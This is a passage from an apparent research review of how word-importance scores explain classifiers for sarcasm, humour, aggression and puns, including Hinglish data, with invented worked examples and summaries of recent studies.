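As a rough check, humorous tweets in the humour dataset average 15.4 words and the other tweets 12.9. The humorous tweets are about 19% longer, which would lower their variance by about 16%, but humour was one of the categories with higher variance. Length also explains sarcasm poorly. Tweets in the sarcasm dataset average 22.2 tokens, slightly more than the 21.3 in the stance dataset, although these counts include punctuation and are not comparable with the word counts for humour.

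Length is a better candidate for explaining why the scores vary differently for overt and covert aggression. Twitter limited tweets to 140 characters when Kumar and colleagues collected most of their material, whereas about a third of the Facebook comments had 150 characters or more. Since overt aggression was more common on Facebook, overtly aggressive posts were probably longer on average. The scores for a comment three times as long as a tweet might have a third of the variance. An effect of that size could explain a modest gap but not a very large one, and the size of the gap can't be determined without the variances.

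### Hashtags, small classes and noisy labels

Sarcasm may have a high variance because the leftover hashtags act as marker words in this dataset. If the classifier relies on "#sarcasm", removing it causes a large drop in confidence and raises the variance, as in the invented 22-word tweet above.

Mazumder and colleagues provide some indirect support. For each of twelve datasets, they measured how far word frequencies differ between the two classes, using a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. Sarcasm had the highest divergence of the twelve at 3.02, compared with 1.60 for humour and 1.22 for hate, and this order matches the reported variances. But part of the gap may be an artefact of the small sample. With only 504 sarcastic tweets, many words are missing from the sarcastic class by chance, which makes the two classes look more different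 than they are.

Their list of errors is more direct evidence, but the cases are hand-picked. One tweet quotes the saying that the whole universe helps people who truly want something, and ends with "#irony". The annotators marked it as not sarcastic. Three models trained only on Hinglish tweets also classified it as not sarcastic, so the hashtag did not decide their output. The three multi-task models, which were also trained on other tasks and on English and Hindi texts, all classified it as sarcastic. The Hinglish study also used a multi-task model, but with different tasks and data, so that model's reliance on hashtags would need a separate test. The evidence about hashtags also doesn't cover humour or covert aggression.

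A variance estimate from a small class is unreliable, though not predictably too high or too low. Swami and colleagues tested their classifiers on a tenth of the data at a time, which leaves about 50 sarcastic tweets per test. If Sengupta and colleagues computed their scores on a sample of that size, a few unusual tweets could change the variance considerably.

Noisy labels, by contrast, have a predictable effect through saturation. If a fifth of the tweets of some recognisable type are mislabelled, the classifier minimises its training loss by giving that type a confidence of 0.80 instead of something near 1. If only 2% are mislabelled, the best confidence is 0.98. The factor p(1 − p) is then 0.16 in the noisy case and 0.02 in the clean one, and the variances differ about 67-fold for equal evidence. The agreement figures fit this account for three of the categories, since annotators agreed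 almost perfectly on hate (0.98) and less well on humour (0.82) and sarcasm (0.79).

Label reliability is harder to judge for aggression, because Kumar and colleagues give one agreement figure for all three levels. *Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition that used 15,000 of the Facebook comments in each of English and Hindi. Participants pointed out several labels that the organisers conceded were highly implausible. The best weighted F1 was 0.64 on Facebook comments in either language, and 0.60 for English and 0.50 for Hindi on posts from another platform. If the doubtful labels lie mostly between covert aggression and the other two levels, as the indirectness of covert attacks would suggest, label noise would explain why the covert scores vary more. The report does not break the doubtful labels down by level.

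Pseudo-labels are a weaker explanation, because hate and sarcasm would have human labels for nearly the same small share of the combined posts (8% and 9%), yet they fell on opposite sides of the comparison. It is also unclear whether pseudo-labels raise or lower the final classifier's confidence. Their errors should lower it, but a model's errors follow patterns that another model can learn, which could raise it.

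### Labels without a marker word

Another, more basic difference may be that insults are identifiable words, whereas covert aggression and most sarcasm have no fixed vocabulary. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied how the absence of a marker word affects explanations. They fine-tuned the same language model 200 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which controls the order of the training texts, the neurons switched off during training and the starting values of the final layer. They then checked whether equally accurate models gave the same explanation for the same text.

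Loncour and colleagues first used a dataset of 10,000 ten-word sentences, with "John" in every sentence of one class and "James" in every sentence of the other. Explanations hardly differed from model to model, and they singled out the name. In a second version, a random word replaced "James", so only the presence of "John" determined the label. All the models could still learn the task perfectly. To measure stability, Loncour and colleagues correlated each model's word scores with the average of the other models' scores. Stability stayed high for sentences with "John" but fell to about 0.7 for sentences without it, where random scores would give about 0. In those sentences, the models tended to give somewhat more weight to words at the beginning and end and around the replaced word.

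The effect also appeared in real texts. Stability differed between French news reports and opinion pieces, and it differed even more between the task of telling those apart and the task of sorting abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but they note that the texts also differed in length and language.

This variance differs from the one in the Hinglish study. Loncour and colleagues compared many models on one text, while Sengupta and colleagues compared many words and texts under one model. A correlation also ignores the size of the scores, so halving all of one model's scores would leave its stability unchanged but cut the variance to a quarter. The attribution methods differed too. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer,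 so it divides the credit among the words that are present even when the label is due to a word's absence.

Leave-one-out scores have no such constraint, and on the artificial sentences they should show the opposite of the Hinglish pattern. Deleting "John" should flip the label, for a score near 1, while the other nine words score near zero, giving a variance of about 0.09 within the sentence. If a sentence doesn't contain "John", deleting a word doesn't change that, so all ten scores and their variance should be close to zero. The lack of a marker word makes explanations less stable across models, but by itself it predicts *less* variance within texts. It can explain the higher variance for sarcasm only if the classifier, lacking a reliable marker, relies on scattered words that happen to matter in one trained model and not in the next.

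### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Recomputing the scores in log-odds would be the easiest test, since it needs only the confidences from the original runs. If saturation caused the gap, the variance for overt aggression should rise to about the level for sarcasm. The effect of label noise would also largely disappear from the comparison, to the extent that the noise acts by lowering confidence. However, log-odds exaggerate tiny changes at the extremes. A fall in confidence from 0.9999 to 0.9998 counts as 0.69, almost as much as halving the odds anywhere else on the scale, but is far too small to affect any decision. It would be sensible to report both scales and check whether a few extremely confident posts dominate the result.

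A researcher could stay on the probability scale and compare overtly aggressive and sarcastic posts matched for length and confidence, for example those with 15 to 20 words and a confidence between 0.75 and 0.85. If the difference in variation disappears, saturation and length are enough to explain it. The matched posts would not be typical, because an overtly aggressive post classified with confidence this low is probably mild or unusual. For overt and covert aggression, the researcher should also compare tweets only with tweets.

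Removing words in pairs can test whether redundancy is the cause. If it is, the interaction between two insults in an overtly aggressive post should be clearly negative, in both log-odds and probability. If the insults are instead uninformative, the interaction should be close to zero. Two clashing words in a sarcastic post should have a positive interaction.

The first step should be to delete "#sarcasm" and "#irony" from every tweet, retrain the classifier and measure how much of the variance for sarcasm remains. A test for wordplay would then track the same word across many posts, record how often its score changes sign, and compare words in puns with the same words used plainly.

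Retraining the model with ten or more random seeds would show whether the ranking of the categories comes from the data or from chance in one run. It would also help connect the Hinglish result to that of Loncour and colleagues. If the variance for sarcasm comes from scattered words that matter only in a particular model, the high-scoring words should change from seed to seed while the variance stays high. If the classifier has instead learned which words clash, the same words should score highest each time.

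## Sarcasm: meaning that depends on other words and on context outside the text

Sarcasm depends on a clash between the literal meaning of the words and what the writer means. Sometimes both sides are in the text, as in "I love waiting in the rain for a cancelled bus". In other posts, one side is in the post the writer is answering, the writer's known opinions or a recent event. A causal importance score can reflect a clash inside the text, though it may spread the credit among the words in a misleading way. It cannot reflect context the classifier never received.

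### A clash inside the text

*Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation* (Riloff, Qadir and colleagues, 2013) describes a common form of sarcasm on Twitter, in which a positive word such as "love" or "enjoy" comes before an undesirable activity or state. Neither part is sarcastic by itself, so "love" and "ignored" both scored high in "I love being ignored".

Most bad situations take more than one word to describe, which makes the scores uneven. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence about the bus an invented confidence of 0.92 for sarcasm.

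| Removed | Remaining text | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | I waiting in the rain for a cancelled bus | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| rain | I love waiting in the for a cancelled bus | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| cancelled | I love waiting in the rain for a bus | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| in the rain for a cancelled bus | I love waiting | 0.20 | 0.72 |

"Rain" and "cancelled" are redundant, since either alone makes the wait unpleasant. Removing the whole phrase shows that the situation matters almost as much as "love".

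Switching languages can also signal sarcasm. *The Register Gap* (2026), a study of Nigerian public discourse, gives the switch from Standard English into Pidgin as an example. Such a switch usually covers several words, and deleting any one of them leaves the others in place, so each could score near zero. Hinglish writers also switch languages within a post. If some of their switches signal sarcasm, word scores could miss them for the same reason, but confirming this would require evidence from Hinglish.

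### A clash with something outside the text

Readers often can't tell from a comment alone whether it is ironic. Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, had three students label 3,020 Reddit comments. The students could ask to see each comment's surrounding thread, the linked web page and the commenter's earlier comments, and they did so for 30% of comments on average. One student changed 86 verdicts from ironic to not ironic after seeing the context.

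One comment congratulated Senator Ted Cruz on a "great idea" and added that it had "made the republicans look like the sane ones". All three students asked for context. The comment came from a forum for conservatives, which on its own suggested that the praise was sincere. But the author had repeatedly derided Cruz in earlier comments, and all three decided that the praise was ironic.

When at least one student labelled a comment ironic, the odds that at least one had asked for context were about 4.5 times as high. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on words, word pairs and punctuation. Its strongest signs of irony were "!", "yeah", "guys", "oh" and "shocked". The classifier's odds of making a mistake were about 2.6 times as high when a student had asked for context, after adjusting for whether the comment was ironic. This correlation doesn't prove that context would have corrected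 the mistakes, since a vague comment may be hard to classify for other reasons.

The same sentence can be ironic in one thread and sincere in another. However good a classifier is, if it receives only the sentence, it must give the same confidence in both threads, and each word must get the same importance score in both.

For example, the reply "Great, exactly what we needed" follows the post "The council will open the clinic on our street in May" in one thread, and the same post with "close" instead of "open" in another. The table uses invented numbers for the label "sarcastic" to compare a classifier that receives only the reply with one that also receives the post.

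| | After "open" | After "close" |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only: confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reply only: score of "Great" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Post and reply: confidence | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Post and reply: score of "Great" | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Post and reply: score of the verb in the post | −0.20 | 0.45 |

If 60% of the people who write these words mean them sarcastically, 0.60 is the best answer a reply-only classifier can give. The score of 0.15 for "Great" correctly describes how the classifier treats the word across all the threads where it might appear, but it gives no information about why this particular reply is sarcastic.

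The second classifier's score of 0.45 for "close" shows that its output depends on the verb in the post, but not that it has connected the closure with "Great". A classifier that had only learned that sarcastic replies tend to follow bad news would also produce a high score for "close". Changing the reply to "That's terrible for my mother" would help to tell the two apart. If "close" still scored about 0.45 for sarcasm, the classifier would be responding to bad news and not to a clash between the post and the reply.

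### Attributions for a fine-tuned Llama-2

In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) examined a classifier of the second kind. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 language models on political Reddit comments whose writers had marked their own sarcasm with "/s". Each input contained the preceding thread as well as the reply. The best version, with 13 billion parameters, correctly classified 83.5% of the test comments. Five human readers averaged 83%, and their majority vote reached 85%. The 83.5% slightly overstates the model's accuracy because it is the highest test result among 216 versions, but the next nine were all within about half a percentage point.

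Gole and Miranskyy then applied two attribution methods to some of the model's correct and incorrect predictions. Integrated gradients typically attributed the predictions to uninformative tokens, such as the marker that opens the sequence and the line breaks and hash signs around the text. A model may gather information about a whole text at such positions, so these attributions are not necessarily a fault in the method. But a moderator could learn nothing about the sarcasm from them.

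SHAP gave more readable results, and one person interpreted them. In one thread, the post was "Morgan Freeman endorses Clinton" and the reply was "I'm officially an atheist now". The model wrongly classified the reply as not sarcastic. The part that mentioned the actor pushed the output towards "sarcastic", and the part about atheism pushed it the other way. Gole and Miranskyy suggest that the model lacked, or did not use, the information that Freeman played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*.

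That reading is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because the missing fact is in neither the post nor the reply and so can't be tested by removing text. Adding text would be a better test. If the post began "Morgan Freeman, who played God, endorses Clinton" and the model then detected the sarcasm, the missing fact probably caused the original error. If the model still failed, the cause would probably be how it combined the facts.

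The model made the opposite error with "Cause the whole system is rigged", calling it sarcastic although its author had not marked it so. Many people in 2016 sincerely believed that elections were rigged, and a reader who knew that might take the remark at face value. In a third case, the text of the post pushed the model towards "not sarcastic", so it missed a sarcastic reply. The post text had the same effect in the matching non-sarcastic case, where the answer happened to be right. If the model had detected a clash between the post and the reply, the effect of the post should have depended on the reply.

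Some of the errors were in the labels. For example, the comment "ummmm, awesome!" is labelled as not sarcastic, presumably because its author left out the "/s". An attribution for such a comment may explain a sensible prediction that was scored as wrong.

### Results for newer models

Fine-tuning still seems to matter for sarcasm, at least with small and older models. GPT-4 reached only about 70% accuracy on the same Reddit comments when Gole and Miranskyy asked it directly. *The Register Gap* cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 did worse than smaller fine-tuned models and asking a model to reason step by step could lower its performance. It also cites a gain of up to 9.87% in F1 from adding retrieved background information to prompts. On posts that combine text and images, *Focus on What You Need* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did poorly without fine-tuning. LLaVA, which also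 processes images, did even worse before fine-tuning but became competitive afterward.

In *MuSAG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) tested models on 214 statements from German satirical television. The open model Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 83.3 with the transcript alone, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86.9 with the transcript and audio. On statements that all annotators labelled the same way, people who heard only the audio scored 87.9, while Gemini scored 66.8.

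Extra context made the models worse. When Scott and colleagues added up to 15 seconds of the programme before each statement, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83.3 to 45.6, below the 52.2 for random guessing. The prompt repeated the statement to be judged, but Scott and colleagues suspect that the models still had trouble linking their answer to the right sentence. In a satirical programme the neighbouring sentences are often sarcastic too, so judging one of them by mistake would easily lead to a wrong answer. A word from the earlier speech could then get a high causal importance score because the model had judged the wrong sentence.

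All these models are older or much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about what the best current systems can do. The results are more relevant to the compact classifiers that platforms can afford to run on every post.

### The same words in a good and a bad situation

A direct way to study context is to keep the words fixed and change what surrounds them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, did this while developing a robot face that reacts as a language model produces text. They built 200 sets of three short texts, each a sentence of context followed by a quotation:

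- **Sarcastic:** a bad situation, then a positive quotation.
- **Sincere:** a good situation, then the identical quotation.
- **Literal:** the bad situation again, then a negative quotation.

They measured valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a meaning is, on a scale from −1 to 1. They did this by taking the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model at a given word and measuring how far it lay along a line from unpleasant words to pleasant ones. At the same positive word in the same quotation, valence was 0.22 lower on average in the bad situation than in the good one. At the end of the text, the difference was 0.19. The main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was very small, and the larger Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results.

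The experiment shows that a model can represent "happy" differently depending on the situation, even when the wording around it is identical. It doesn't show whether the model recognised sarcasm, because an unpleasant opening sentence might lower the valence of everything after it, including a neutral word such as "table". At the end of the text, the sarcastic and literal versions differed by less than 0.15 in 81.5% of the sets, as expected if the opening sentence largely determined the reading. Measuring a neutral word in the same position would have tested this possibility.

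Valence is also not a causal importance score. Liu and colleagues did not remove words or measure a sarcasm classifier's confidence. But their texts would suit such a test well. A researcher could remove the same positive word from both versions of a text and compare the word's importance scores. If the classifier used the clash between the word and the situation, the word should support "sarcastic" much more strongly in the version with the bad situation.

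### When the score moves and the label stays the same

In speech, tone of voice can supply one side of the clash. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, studied this with a method much like leave-one-out. They made three altered versions of each recording in a set of 3,960 Mandarin and 690 English utterances. The first kept the words but flattened the pitch and loudness. The second kept the melody of the voice but blurred the sounds so that the words were hard to make out. The third combined both changes.

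The words are obscured in both the second and third versions, so comparing the two gives a causal importance score for tone. In Qwen3-Omni, tone raised the log-odds of sarcasm for 74.8% of the Mandarin utterances and 82.5% of the English ones, but the model still labelled every utterance in both versions as not sarcastic.

Tone also did little to separate sarcastic from sincere speech. Sun and colleagues found that it raised the score of a random sarcastic utterance more than that of a random sincere one 56.6% of the time in Mandarin and 52.4% in English, where chance is 50%. Expressive speech therefore made the model somewhat more likely to label an utterance sarcastic, almost regardless of whether it was.

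Similarly, "great" might have a positive score in nearly every post, sarcastic or sincere, without helping the classifier tell the two apart. The score shows only that the output responds to the word. A researcher would have to compare the word's scores in sarcastic and sincere posts to find out whether it helps identify sarcasm.

Removing words has side effects in speech, as it does in text. When the words were unintelligible, Qwen3-Omni gave longer English utterances lower scores (a correlation of −0.72). The sarcastic utterances were longer on average (5.8 seconds against 4.5), so the model ranked them below the sincere ones more often than not. Some of the apparent effect of removing the words therefore came from utterance length. After Sun and colleagues balanced the utterances for length, the words still helped the model more than the tone did, but the advantage in English fell by more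 than half.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Hear What They Expect* that two Qwen models associated sarcasm with raised pitch and irregular pauses, although these cues did not mark sarcasm in the study's Mandarin and English recordings. Changing only pitch and pauses led the models to label up to 60% of sincere utterances as sarcastic.

### Scoring the preceding posts and whole phrases

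The smallest change to the method is to score the words of the preceding posts along with those of the reply. This can show that "close" in the news about the clinic affected the classifier's output, which scoring the reply alone would not reveal. Each extra word requires one more run, and the classifier must have been trained on posts together with their context. The five Hinglish corpora consist of single posts or comments, so a classifier trained on them would first need new data that includes context.

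Such scores measure real effects on the output, but they list words separately. Gole and Miranskyy's SHAP values covered the whole thread and gave credit to the mention of Morgan Freeman, but did not connect it to "atheist". Gole and Miranskyy did not separately test whether the values were faithful, meaning that they matched what drove the model's output. The comprehensiveness test that Rehman and colleagues used would be one way to check.

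Context can also predict sarcasm without clashing with the utterance. When Sun and colleagues supplied the preceding dialogue in writing, Qwen3-Omni ranked a random sarcastic Mandarin utterance above a random sincere one 67.3% of the time, even with the words blurred and the tone flattened. Without the dialogue, the figure was 47.1%. Some conversations are apparently more likely to lead to sarcasm, whatever the speaker says next. High importance scores for words in the preceding posts may reflect that tendency.

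Removing whole phrases restores the credit that "in the rain for a cancelled bus" loses when its words are removed one at a time. Testing every sequence of consecutive words in a 22-word tweet takes 254 runs of the classifier, and limiting the phrases to five words reduces that to 101. The resulting scores are as faithful as any leave-one-out score because they also measure the effect of a deletion. But longer deletions make the remaining text less natural, and a phrase that includes both "love" and "rain" will score high without showing how the two are related. Phrase removal also doesn't help when the sarcasm depends on a clash between the text and something outside it.

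### Explaining by similar examples

Wen and Rezapour (2025), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, argue that word scores are poorly suited to sarcasm. When a writer uses an analogy and no strongly emotional words, the scores may be similar for every word, and people can't interpret them. One of their examples is a reply to news that an Australian state might ban cigarettes for anyone born after 2000: "yes, because drug prohibition always work so well."

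Their model explains a decision by showing similar comments from its training data, together with the posts those comments answered. It first turns the comment and the nearest preceding post into a list of numbers. It then measures the distance d to each of 20 typical examples per label, called prototypes, and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−d²/σ²)

σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The formula here leaves out a tiny constant. The model also separately compares the comment's sentiment words and the rest of its text with prototypes for positive and negative sentiment. The last layer weighs all these similarities to produce the probability of sarcasm.

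During training, the model learns to treat the sentiment words in a sarcastic comment as opposite in sentiment to the rest. In "Oh no, a rainy day again! This is great!", the word "great" is positive and the rest should count as negative. This approach raised F1 on Reddit comments from 81.1 to 83.0.

The nearest prototype to the reply about cigarettes was a comment on plain cigarette packaging in Britain: "I'm sure that'll stop people from smoking." A moderator can see at once that both writers mock a policy by pretending to believe in it, which word scores can't show.

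The examples are more likely to be faithful than an explanation added afterwards, because the model computes its prediction from the similarities. But they cover only part of the computation, since Wen and Rezapour show no examples for the sentiment prototypes, which feed into the same last layer and are where the model represents the clash. The distance also doesn't show why two comments are close. Several of the matches for the cigarette reply share its theme of government bans and regulation, so the model may have matched the topic rather than the irony.

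Wen and Rezapour ask how well the explanations represent the model's reasoning, but they answer with two case studies in which they highlighted the matching words by hand. A simple leave-one-out test would be to zero out the similarity to the nearest prototype and recompute the probability, which would show how much that example mattered.

### Explaining in sentences

*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) divides the judgement of sarcasm into parts that a person can read. One language model rates the literal meaning of a text from −1 to 1. Another describes a situation in which someone might have written it, and a third rates how people would normally feel about that situation. The system calculates the difference between the two ratings and checks whether one is positive and the other negative. A fourth model rates how well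 the text fits a sarcastic intention. Logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, combines these numbers into a probability that the text is sarcastic.

For the pupil who is "so happy" about homework, the literal rating might be 0.8 and the expected feeling −0.6, a difference of 1.4. This difference measures the clash directly, which no word score does, and its effect on the probability can be calculated exactly because the formula's weights are known. The language models also write a reason for each rating, but the formula does not use these reasons, and a convincing reason could have little to do with how the model arrived at the rating.

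The described situation is unreliable for replies, because the input is a single text and the model has to infer the context from the words whose meaning is in doubt. It could not tell whether "Great, exactly what we needed" followed the opening of the clinic or its closure. Supplying the real thread instead of the inferred situation would be an improvement.

Explanations written entirely in sentences can also describe what a covert attack is meant to achieve. In *HateMirage*, Kasu, Biradar and colleagues (2026) collected 4,530 hateful comments that build on false claims, some originally in Hinglish. Each comment comes with an explanation of its target, the writer's intent and the likely social implication. One comment asks whether the people at a gathering had gone there to catch corona. The question contains no insult, but according to its explanation, it casts doubt on the motives for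 the gathering and implies recklessness. This is close to what a moderator needs to judge covert aggression.

GPT-4 wrote these reference explanations with the help of fact-checking articles, and reviewers checked samples. Kasu and colleagues also had people write explanations for 500 comments. GPT-4's explanations were compared with these on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, and scored 0.75 for the target, 0.70 for the intent and 0.58 for the implication. Seven smaller models then wrote explanations, and their best scores for similarity to GPT-4's were 0.66, 0.62 and 0.56, in the same order. In sarcastic or indirect comments, a model sometimes named an organisation as the target when the writer was criticising a journalist.

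These figures measure agreement with a reference text, not faithfulness to a classifier. Every comment was already known to be hateful, so there was no classification decision to explain. If a platform used one model to flag posts and another to write the explanations, an explanation could describe the intent correctly even though the first model had flagged the post because of a group's name. Kasu and colleagues leave tests of faithfulness to future work. One such test would be to change as few words as possible so that the stated intent no longer applied, then check whether the classifier's confidence fell.

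## Wordplay: one word with two senses

A pun gives one word two meanings, whereas the two sides of a sarcastic clash usually come from different words or from outside the text. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, break a pun into a pun word, an alternative word and a sense for each. The surrounding words must support both senses, and the senses must differ enough to create a contrast.

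A homographic pun uses one word in two senses. In "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me", "hit" means both that the ball struck the speaker and that the answer suddenly became clear. "Ball" and "getting bigger" support the first sense, and "wondering why" supports the second. A heterographic pun plays on two words that sound alike but are spelled differently, and only one of them appears in the text. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", "boat" supports "sail", while "bought" and "for" make the reader think of "sale".

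### One score for both senses

Deleting "hit" removes both senses at once, so its causal importance score does not show which sense affected the classifier. Suppose two classifiers estimate the probability that the sentence about the ball is a pun. Classifier A has learned to detect both senses, while classifier B has only learned that jokes often end with a sudden realisation. The numbers are invented.

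| In place of "hit" | Senses that remain | Confidence, A | Confidence, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit (original) | Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nothing | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| struck | Both | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| dawned on | Realisation | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| bruised | Blow | 0.30 | 0.22 |

"Hit" has an importance score of 0.70 for both classifiers, but B would also classify "I was wondering where my keys were; then it hit me" as a pun. Replacing "hit" with words that keep only one of its senses shows how the classifiers differ.

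Scores for the neighbouring words have the same limitation. If deleting "ball" and deleting "wondering" each lowered A's confidence by 0.30, the two words would get the same score, although they support different senses. Both would probably have positive interactions with "hit", which would show that each word works together with "hit" but not which sense it supports.

One alternative is to measure the senses directly. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Pun Generation*, describe a measure of ambiguity that starts from the probability of each meaning m₁ and m₂, given the content words w of the sentence:

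ambiguity = −[P(m₁ | w) log P(m₁ | w) + P(m₂ | w) log P(m₂ | w)]

With base-2 logarithms, ambiguity is 1 when the two meanings are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. Suppose the blow and the realisation each have a probability of 0.5. If deleting "ball" lowers the probability of the blow to 0.2, and deleting "wondering" raises it to 0.8, ambiguity falls to 0.72 in both cases. The ambiguity score again doesn't distinguish the two words, but the probabilities show that "ball" supports the blow and "wondering" supports the realisation. A humour classifier doesn't output these probabilities, so a researcher would need a second model to estimate them, and that model might interpret the sentence differently.

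In the joke about the boat, "sale" cannot receive a score because it is not in the text. Filling the gap with likely words, one of the removal methods described earlier, should work well here because a language model would probably complete "I bought a boat because it was for" with "sale", which turns the pun into an ordinary sentence. This method would probably fail for the joke about the ball, because the most likely word in "then it ___ me" is "hit" itself. The averaged score could then be close to zero even for a classifier that correctly detected the pun.

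### "Main" in Hindi and English

Hinglish also has words with two senses where the writer intends no joke. For example, "main" means "primary" in English and "I" in Hindi, and the two words happen to be spelled the same. A post normally uses "main" in only one of these senses, whereas the pun uses both senses of "hit".

The importance score for "main" does not show whether the classifier treated it as the English word or the Hindi one. A researcher can test this by replacing it with "primary" and then, separately, with मैं, the Hindi word in Devanagari script. If confidence hardly changes with "primary" but falls sharply with मैं, the classifier was probably treating "main" as English. The test works only if the classifier was trained on Hindi in both Latin and Devanagari script.

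Pooling scores by spelling also combines unrelated words. If "main" supported a label when it meant "I" and counted against it when it meant "primary", its score would vary from post to post without any wordplay. Some of the variation that Chakraborty and Masud attribute to wordplay could come from words that are spelled the same in both languages.

Real puns can rely on the same overlap. The joke about Anurag Kashyap depends on the director's first name also being a Hindi word for affection, so deleting "Anurag" removes both senses.

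### Puns with the pun word replaced

Zangari and Marcuzzo tested whether language models detect when a pun no longer works. For the PunBreak dataset, they took 100 homographic and 100 heterographic puns and replaced the pun word in four ways, each meant to ruin the joke. One original is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" suggests "drag on". The table shows how often four models correctly labeled a ruined version as not a pun, using the prompt that had worked best for each model.

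| Replacement | Example | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | brag gone | 33% | 23% | 11% | 12% |
| Synonym of the pun word | wyvern | 37% | 35% | 26% | 18% |
| Random word | tick | 58% | 49% | 42% | 22% |
| Synonym of the alternative word | prolong | 59% | 52% | 35% | 25% |

The models recognised 91% to 100% of the original puns and correctly rejected 85% to 99% of a control group of unrelated sentences, so they were not labelling everything a pun. They erred mostly on sentences that closely resembled puns.

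Zangari and Marcuzzo did not compute word scores, but their figures yield a rough average score for the pun word. GPT-4o labeled 93% of the intact puns as puns, and 42% of the versions where a random word replaced the pun word. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, the pun word's average score is about 0.5. For Gemini it is only 0.19, so Gemini's answer usually didn't depend on the pun word. When the replacement sounds similar to the pun word, GPT-4o's average falls to 0.25, which makes the same pun words look half as important.

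A graded score would probably also be low when the answer stayed the same. Zangari and Marcuzzo found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 was very high when they answered "pun" but much lower when they answered "not a pun".

Some of the errors are debatable, since "brag gone" still sounds a lot like "drag on" and a generous reader might accept it as a bad pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that language experts did not fully validate the new datasets and that some accidental puns may remain. This objection is weaker for random words, but GPT-4o still accepted more than four in ten of those.

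The best prompts also asked the models to name the pun word and the alternative word, which a word score leaves out. On a set of newly collected puns, GPT-4o correctly named an average of 1.5 of the two words. Its explanations for ruined puns were much worse. Five native English speakers reviewed 80 of its errors and found that in 66, the context did not support a claimed sense. In 50, the two words were not similar enough in sound or spelling. For "a tendency to wyvern", one model proposed a pun on "wizen", meaning to shrivel. A moderator might learn more from such an explanation than from a word score, but the explanation could describe a joke that isn't there.

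### Stock patterns

Many English puns follow familiar patterns, and a classifier can learn these patterns without learning how the puns work. Zangari and Marcuzzo identified six of these patterns in the standard test set, including "Old … never die, they just …", "She was only a … daughter, but …" and "I used to be … but …". Of the 173 test texts that matched one of the six, 171 were puns.

They tested the effect on 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each pattern. One pair consists of "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" and the same sentence with "chaotic" in place of "a joke". When GPT-4o called a text in the standard set a pun, it was right 98% of the time. On the new pairs, this fell to 80%. DeepSeek-R1 found 98% of the puns in the new pairs, but only 70% of the texts it called puns were puns. The pattern "Old … never die" produced many false alarms, while sentences beginning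 with "When the" produced few.

Zangari and Marcuzzo also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model of the kind often used as a text classifier. It scored an F1 of 92.5 on the standard test set, 64.0 on the newly collected puns and 65.7 on puns that differed from their non-pun partners by a single word. Half the texts in each of the two harder sets are puns, so calling every text a pun would score 66.7, slightly better than RoBERTa did.

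Zangari and Marcuzzo kept every pun word and alternative word in the training set out of the test set, so RoBERTa could not have reached 92.5 by memorising pun words. The six patterns cover only 22% of the test puns, so they do not fully explain the result either. But the non-puns include proverbs such as "Better go about than fall into the ditch", so a classifier could also do well by telling jokes from proverbs. Even before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's internal representations separated the puns from the non-puns fairly well, and some of the clusters matched stock patterns.

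These results suggest that the pun word may get a low causal importance score from such a classifier because the stock pattern around it determines the prediction, though the study didn't test this. The invented numbers below show how this might look for "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", given a confidence of 0.98 on the full text.

| Removed | Remaining text | Confidence | Score |
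|---|---|---|---|
| interest | Old bankers never die, they just lose | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| never | Old bankers die, they just lose interest | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| just | Old bankers never die, they lose interest | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Old, never die, they just | bankers lose interest | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The low score for "interest" would correctly show that the model barely uses the word, even though the joke depends on it. Each word of the pattern also scores low when deleted alone, because the pattern remains recognisable without it. Deleting the whole pattern reveals that the classifier relies on it. "Bankers lose interest" still contains the complete pun, so a classifier that had detected the double meaning should have stayed fairly confident.

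### Results from 2026

All the language models that Zangari and Marcuzzo tested are now out of date, but *I See What You Did There* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in models that process both images and text. It finds that these models misclassify non-puns as puns because they match superficial patterns, and that they tend to give whatever answer the prompt implies. Fine-tuning on non-puns made them better at recognising non-puns.

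*Words at Play* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether ten audio models could detect a spoken pun, find the pun word and infer its meanings. Most models detected puns better than chance and could roughly locate more than half of the pun words, but they did much worse at naming the exact word. Part of that difficulty comes from transcribing speech. Still, the gap shows that a model can correctly detect a pun without finding the right word.

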